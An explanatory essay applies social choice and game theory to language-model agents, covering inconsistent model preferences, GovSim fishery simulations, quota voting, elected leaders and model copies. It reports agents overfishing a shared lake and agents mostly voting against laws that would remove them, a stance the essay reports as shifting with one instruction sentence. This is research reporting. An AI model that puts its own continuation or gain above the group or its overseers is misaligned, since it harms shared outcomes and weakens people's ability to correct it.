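Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this pattern more than one set of scores allows, and they still did when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order fixed. For example, the choices of a single model, GPT-OSS 20B, formed a Condorcet cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice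 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five orderings, picked at random with fixed weights. This often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ordering, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, but it made little or no difference for jokes and city populations. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5. It was 1 for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes, where it was about 3. In nine of the 28 combinations of language model and task, it was about 1.1 or less.

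These numbers are somewhat uncertain. In the fixed-wording test, violations occurred for every model and task, including those where one ordering fitted best, so a violation alone isn't evidence of several orderings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce similar patterns. Their method also became less accurate on artificial data with five orderings, which is close to the highest numbers they report.

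An ordering is also not always a preference. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked the 50 cities by population, it put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. That inconsistency reflects confusion about Denver's population rather than competing values. The car dilemmas look more like a conflict of values, but those orderings could also be hard to interpret, as they were for Gemma 3 12B.

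If an agent switches between orderings, the formula still works for each choice separately, but the result is a lottery. In the top-and-left table, suppose the second agent always ranks b, a, c, so right is its dominant strategy. The first agent ranks b, a, c 70% of the time and c, a, b the other 30%. It picks top 70% of the time and bottom 30%, so the outcome is b 70% of the time and a 30%. No single ranking for the first agent explains this. Changing the 70/30 weights changes the lottery even if both of its rankings stay the same, so a theory of such agents would need the weights as inputs.

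Many AI agents act on someone's instructions, though, and R can then contain the users' orderings instead of the models' own. Gibbard's theorem requires the game form to handle every possible ranking of the outcomes, which is easier to justify here than for human preferences because a user could in principle instruct an agent to pursue any ranking. A researcher can also rerun a system with different goals and observe what happens at other profiles, whereas what would happen in a human society is mostly guesswork.

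Agents can have clear goals without their behaviour depending on those goals in a regular way. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues studied, agents were biased towards the first proposal, so the same preferences could lead to different purchases when businesses replied in a different order. One can treat the order of replies as part of the game form, which gives one social choice function for each order, but a customer would need to know the order to know which function applied.

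## A fishery run by language-model agents

Boats that share a lake act separately, but the fish one boat catches can no longer breed and replenish the stock for the others. The same boats could also vote on how much to catch. A fishery therefore shows what changes, and what doesn't, when a group that has acted separately starts to decide together. Researchers have simulated a fishery run by language-model agents, both with and without votes.

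### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private. The software carries out all five choices at once and publishes them, and the agents then discuss the results in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents can repeat this catch indefinitely.

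Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards greed or restraint. They also built two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. Each model played each scenario five times. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

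When the four most successful models were tested without discussions between agents, overuse rose by just over a fifth. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened the average run by four months. A newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

Newer models seem to do better. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Without laws, at least one agent was still fishing after twelve rounds in 72.5% of the runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because Rehm's agents also had to catch seven units a round or drop out.

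### Why a boat takes too much

A two-month version of the lake makes the incentives easy to see. Five boats share a stock of 100 tons of fish. In the first month, each boat can take up to 20 tons. The remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons, and in the second month the boats split the stock equally. Suppose for now that each owner cares only about the total weight of fish her own boat lands.

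| First-month catches | Fish left | Second-month stock | Total for each boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 10 | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| One takes 20, four take 10 | 40 | 80 | 36 for the one, 26 for the four |
| One takes 10, four take 20 | 10 | 20 | 14 for the one, 24 for the four |
| All take 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Once the boats have taken a total of 50 tons, each extra ton leaves two fewer tons in the lake in the second month. The boat that takes it bears only a fifth of that loss, 0.4 tons, so it comes out 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four boats lose 0.4 tons each. Below 50 tons, an extra ton doesn't reduce the second month's stock. Taking 20 tons is therefore a dominant strategy. If all five agents act selfishly, each ends up with 20 tons when it could have had 30, much as the two selfish firms at the cable both sent at full speed.

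This is a collective action problem. Everyone in the group would gain if all contributed, but each member does better by leaving it to the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) credits the economist Mancur Olson with formalising this free-riding logic in 1965. The same logic applies to work teams. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, describe a result by the economist Bengt Holmström about teams that share their output equally while each member bears the full burden of their own effort. If the members are purely selfish, the equilibrium is for all of them to shirk.

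Whether a boat gains by overfishing depends on the number of boats. With n boats, the one that takes an extra ton bears 2/n tons of the loss. A single boat would lose two tons for every extra ton it took, so it would hold back. With two boats, the one that took the extra ton would break even. With three or more, it gains by overfishing, and with fifty it gains a net 0.96 tons for each extra ton.

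Language models show a similar pattern. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for a shared resource, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total welfare (0%) to the best (100%), the population ended up at 91% when the strategies played in groups of 4, and at 15% when they played in groups of 64.

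Game theory can predict the overfishing without social choice theory. The mapping from the owners' preferences to the catch is a social choice function, and it violates weak Pareto because all five owners prefer 30 tons to 20. But these facts only redescribe what already follows from the owners' dominant strategies.

The prediction depends on the owners being selfish. Yu and Pant model loyalty as caring about teammates' success. Suppose an owner on this lake values a ton landed by another boat at a fraction w of a ton landed by her own. An extra ton is then worth 0.6 − 4 × 0.4w to her. This is negative when w exceeds 3/8, so a moderately loyal owner stops when the total catch reaches 50.

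The prediction is also weaker for longer games, where a boat that ruins the lake loses many months of fishing. In the game that *Draining the Energy Commons* analyses, selfish agents sustain the resource under the standard settings and deplete it only when they give the future less weight.

### Ranking catches that nobody chose

Suppose a harbour authority has too few inspectors to hold every boat to 10 tons. It can hold four boats to 10 and let the fifth take 20, or impose a looser limit of 13 on all five. With the looser limit, the boats take 65 tons, the remaining 35 double to 70, and each boat ends with 13 + 14 = 27 tons.

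| | Four boats held to 10 | All boats held to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 36, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| Sum | 140 | 135 |
| Worst-off boat | 26 | 27 |
| Product | about 16.5 million | about 14.3 million |

The sum of the boats' totals is higher when only four boats are inspected, but the worst-off boat's total is higher under the common limit. The product, which Endriss described as something of a compromise between those two criteria, is also higher when only four are inspected. Weak Pareto doesn't rank the two options, because the owner of the fifth boat prefers the 36 tons it gets when only the others are inspected to the 27 it gets under the common limit, while the other four owners prefer 27 under the common limit to 26.

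The authority therefore has to choose a criterion, and that is a social choice question even though nobody has voted. This is the evaluative use of the theory, and the game itself can't replace it. Knowing exactly what every boat will do under each policy doesn't tell the authority which policy is better. (If it could hold all five boats to 10 tons, it wouldn't face this problem. Thirty tons each beats both policies on all three criteria, so the conflict arises only because the best outcome is out of reach.)

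Similar conflicts appear in the experiments. Willis and colleagues measure welfare by total reward, which they call utilitarian, while Piatti and colleagues report total catch, equality and survival separately because they think no single number can summarize the result. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders with assigned personalities to GovSim. In groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents, those that elected leaders from a mostly self-interested set of candidates caught 207 units on average, with an equality score of 0.80 (1 means equal catches). Groups with a fixed, public-spirited leader caught 173 units, with a score of 0.95. The fish stock survived in every run for both kinds of group, so which did better depends on how much equality matters relative to total catch.

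### Voting on a quota

Now let the owners vote on a first-month quota that applies to every boat, and assume for the moment that the boats obey it.

| Quota | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Raising the quota by one ton reduces each boat's later catch by two tons, while a boat that secretly takes an extra ton reduces its own later catch by only 0.4 tons. An owner who wants the most fish in total will therefore vote for a quota of 10 tons, even if she would have taken 20 when fishing separately.

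Some owners need fish sooner, such as one who has to land 12 tons in the first month to repay a loan. Up to 12 tons, she would rather have one ton now than two next month, but beyond that she wouldn't. Her ideal quota is 12, and on either side of 12 she likes a quota less the further it is from 12. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and Black's result about majority voting requires them. A single-peaked ranking can be lopsided, because the definition doesn't compare quotas on opposite sides of the peak.

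If the five owners' ideal quotas are 10, 10, 12, 15 and 20, then 12 beats every other quota in a pairwise vote. The owners whose ideals are 12, 15 and 20 prefer it to anything lower, and the owners whose ideals are 10, 10 and 12 prefer it to anything higher. With any odd number of voters who have such preferences, the median (middle) ideal point beats every alternative. The owner who wants 12 isn't a dictator, because she gets her way only while her ideal is the median.

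Majority voting on quotas can produce a cycle when preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose three owners choose among quotas of 10, 15 and 20 tons. One ranks them 10, 15, 20, and another ranks them 15, 20, 10. The third has a buyer who will accept only a full load of 20 tons. If he can't have that, he would rather save the fish for later, so he ranks the quotas 20, 10, 15. His preferences are not single-peaked because he likes the middle quota least. Majorities then prefer 10 to 15, 15 to 20, and 20 to 10, which is Condorcet's cycle.

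The voting rule also matters. Under plurality, the five owners would get a quota of 10, because two want it and the other ideals have one vote each, even though three of the five prefer 12 to 10. Averaging the ideals gives 13.4, but then the owner who wants 15 could claim to want 20 and raise the average to 14.4. Taking the median of the stated ideals removes this incentive. An owner above the median can move it only by claiming to want less than the median, which pulls the quota away from her ideal. The reverse holds for an owner below it. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and there is no dictator. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the owners' preferences are restricted to single-peaked ones.

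Owners may also have to vote on more than one thing at once. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language-model agents, includes a task in which five agents vote on both the minimum contribution to a common fund and the strength of its sanctions. Black's result requires the options to lie along a single line, so it doesn't guarantee a majority winner among combinations of the two.

### Electing a leader

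In Faulkner and colleagues' experiment, agents vote for a leader instead of a quota. Each round, four candidates propose plans for the lake, the other agents elect one by plurality, and every agent then chooses its own catch in private. The table shows results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful. Each run lasted at most six rounds.

| Group | Total catch | Rounds survived | Runs that lasted | Equality |
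|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Elected leader, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Fixed leader, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53% | 0.85 |
| Fixed public-spirited leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

Across all their experiments, Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with groups that had no leader. It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from voting, because the groups with elections also contained four agents with assigned personalities. Some of these agents were altruistic and often took very little. The leader also sent the group a report on everyone's catch.

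Groups with a good fixed leader did better than groups that held elections, and groups with a bad one did far worse. Voters usually picked candidates who cared about the group and often gave competitive ones no votes, so elections mostly protected the group from bad leaders.

### Making the quota stick

Voting on a quota doesn't change what an owner gains by catching more fish. If the owners choose a quota of 12 tons each and nobody enforces it, an owner who takes a thirteenth ton still gains 0.6 tons, so selfish owners would vote for 12 and then take 20.

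If boats care only about their total catch, a fine of more than 0.6 tons for each excess ton would make obeying an equilibrium, because no boat would gain by cheating while the others kept to 12 tons. To make obeying a dominant strategy, the fine would have to be more than a whole ton, because an extra ton does the lake no harm when the other boats take very little. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fine has to be twice as large. It also has to be larger for impatient owners, since one who values a ton now as much as three tons next month gains the equivalent of 2.6 of next month's tons from each excess ton. Analyzing an enforced quota takes both social choice theory, to explain which quota the vote produces, and game theory, to explain whether the boats will keep to it, because the fine changes the game they are playing.

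Enforcement creates a second collective action problem. In the experiments of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an agent can pay one token to take three from another agent. Punishing free-riders can help the whole group, but each agent would prefer that someone else paid for it.

Agents may also punish the wrong members. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a game in which they contributed to a common fund, and the option to punish slightly lowered contributions. The agents punished higher contributors more, although a model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead.

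Groups that write their own rules may avoid sanctions. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside optimisation process selected. The outside process found a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. One discussing group instead required each player to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. The simulation never made these deductions, so the agents read the rule and decided whether to comply.

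Rehm's agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. If a law won a majority, the software enforced it by running it in every later round. With plenty of fish, the share of runs that reached the end without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21).

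In another version, the lake shrank until its sustainable catch was 28 units, enough to feed four of the five agents at seven units each. The power to pass laws raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. If every agent had voted purely for its own survival, a law removing one named agent would have passed four to one. But the agents that such laws would have spared voted for them only 18% of the time, and the agents they named did so 6% of the time.

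Rehm's description of a law also affected the vote. In a separate test, 54.7% of votes favoured a law that would remove an agent in a later round. When the ballot included a truthful line naming that agent, approval of the same law fell to 32.6%. A voting rule takes voters' preferences as given, so it can't correct for preferences that change with the wording of the ballot.

Giving the agents more time to reason raised the success rate on the shrinking lake to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a starting reserve of 100 units. All eleven successful groups with extra reasoning had exiled members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with the reserve kept all five agents. Rehm's measure counts only starvation as a failure, so the two changes score equally. The reserve would score higher on a criterion that included the welfare of the exiled agents.

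### One model in several boats

GovSim's five agents are copies of one model, and later studies often keep this design. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps it so that differences in ability don't affect the results. It is unclear whether five copies of one model count as five deciders or one.

Copies can reason about each other in two ways. If a copy treats the other four catches as fixed, it should take 20 tons. If it assumes that the others will do whatever it does, it should take 10, because the choice is then between everyone ending up with 30 tons and everyone ending up with 20. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which kind of reasoning is right, but experiments can show what the models do.

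In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in GovSim without letting them talk. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the fish lasted 5.6 of the 12 rounds on average, and the clean river in the pollution scenario lasted 1.4. Prompting each copy to predict the others raised these averages only to 7.6 and 1.6. Yuan and colleagues explain that a copy expecting the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

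Groups using the paper's own method did much better, lasting 11.9 and 10.1 rounds. The method tells each agent to work out whether what one user takes leaves less for the others and, if so, to divide the resource into shares according to the agents' labels (A0 to A4). All the groups used the same model, so the restraint came from the shared instruction about how to divide the resource.

In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study what would happen if the company behind a model cared about the combined results of all its clients. They treat each provider as a single player that tells its clients what to do. In one example, clients meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that client loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One provider advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%.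 The large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The small one tells its clients to defect, because they mostly meet cooperators. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small one's lose 0.4.

If a provider on the two-month lake guides k boats and wants to maximize their combined catch, it gains 1 − 0.4k tons from each extra ton above 50. This is positive for two boats but negative for three. The table assumes that the provider divides its catch equally and that the remaining boats are selfish and independent.

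| Boats with the provider | Total for each of its boats | Total for each other boat | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 40 | 150 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 40 | 150 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |

With three or more boats, the provider leaves enough fish for the stock to recover fully, whatever the independent boats take. The combined total is as high as it can be, but the independent boats get most of the benefit. An owner would gain by leaving a provider that guides four or five boats, since she would end up with 40 tons. She wouldn't gain by leaving a provider that guides three, because it would have no reason to restrain its remaining two boats, and everyone would end up with 20. Shaki and colleagues keep each provider's share of clients fixed and leave switching for future work. They also say that their theory isn't a claim about current systems, which developers typically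 optimise for each user separately.

Social choice theory needs one preference ordering for each individual, but those individuals don't have to act independently. Shaki and colleagues call independent strategic actors a basic premise of both social choice theory and game theory, but this is true only of game theory, where the number of players changes the prediction, as it does in the table. If a single program makes the decisions for all five boats, there are still five owners with different ideal quotas.

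Votes by copies of a model are harder to interpret when the copies have no owners. On Rehm's shrinking lake, agents approved laws for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence to their instructions about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one that told them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Someone who can add a sentence to every voter's instructions may have more influence over the result than any voter.

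A provider that makes all the decisions still has to settle conflicts between its clients. Suppose it guides the three boats whose owners want quotas of 12, 15 and 20, while the other two boats take 20 tons each. The stock can recover fully only if the provider's three boats take no more than 10 tons between them in the first month. Their combined catch over both months is 70 tons however the provider divides those 10, so maximising the total doesn't determine which owner should get the early fish.
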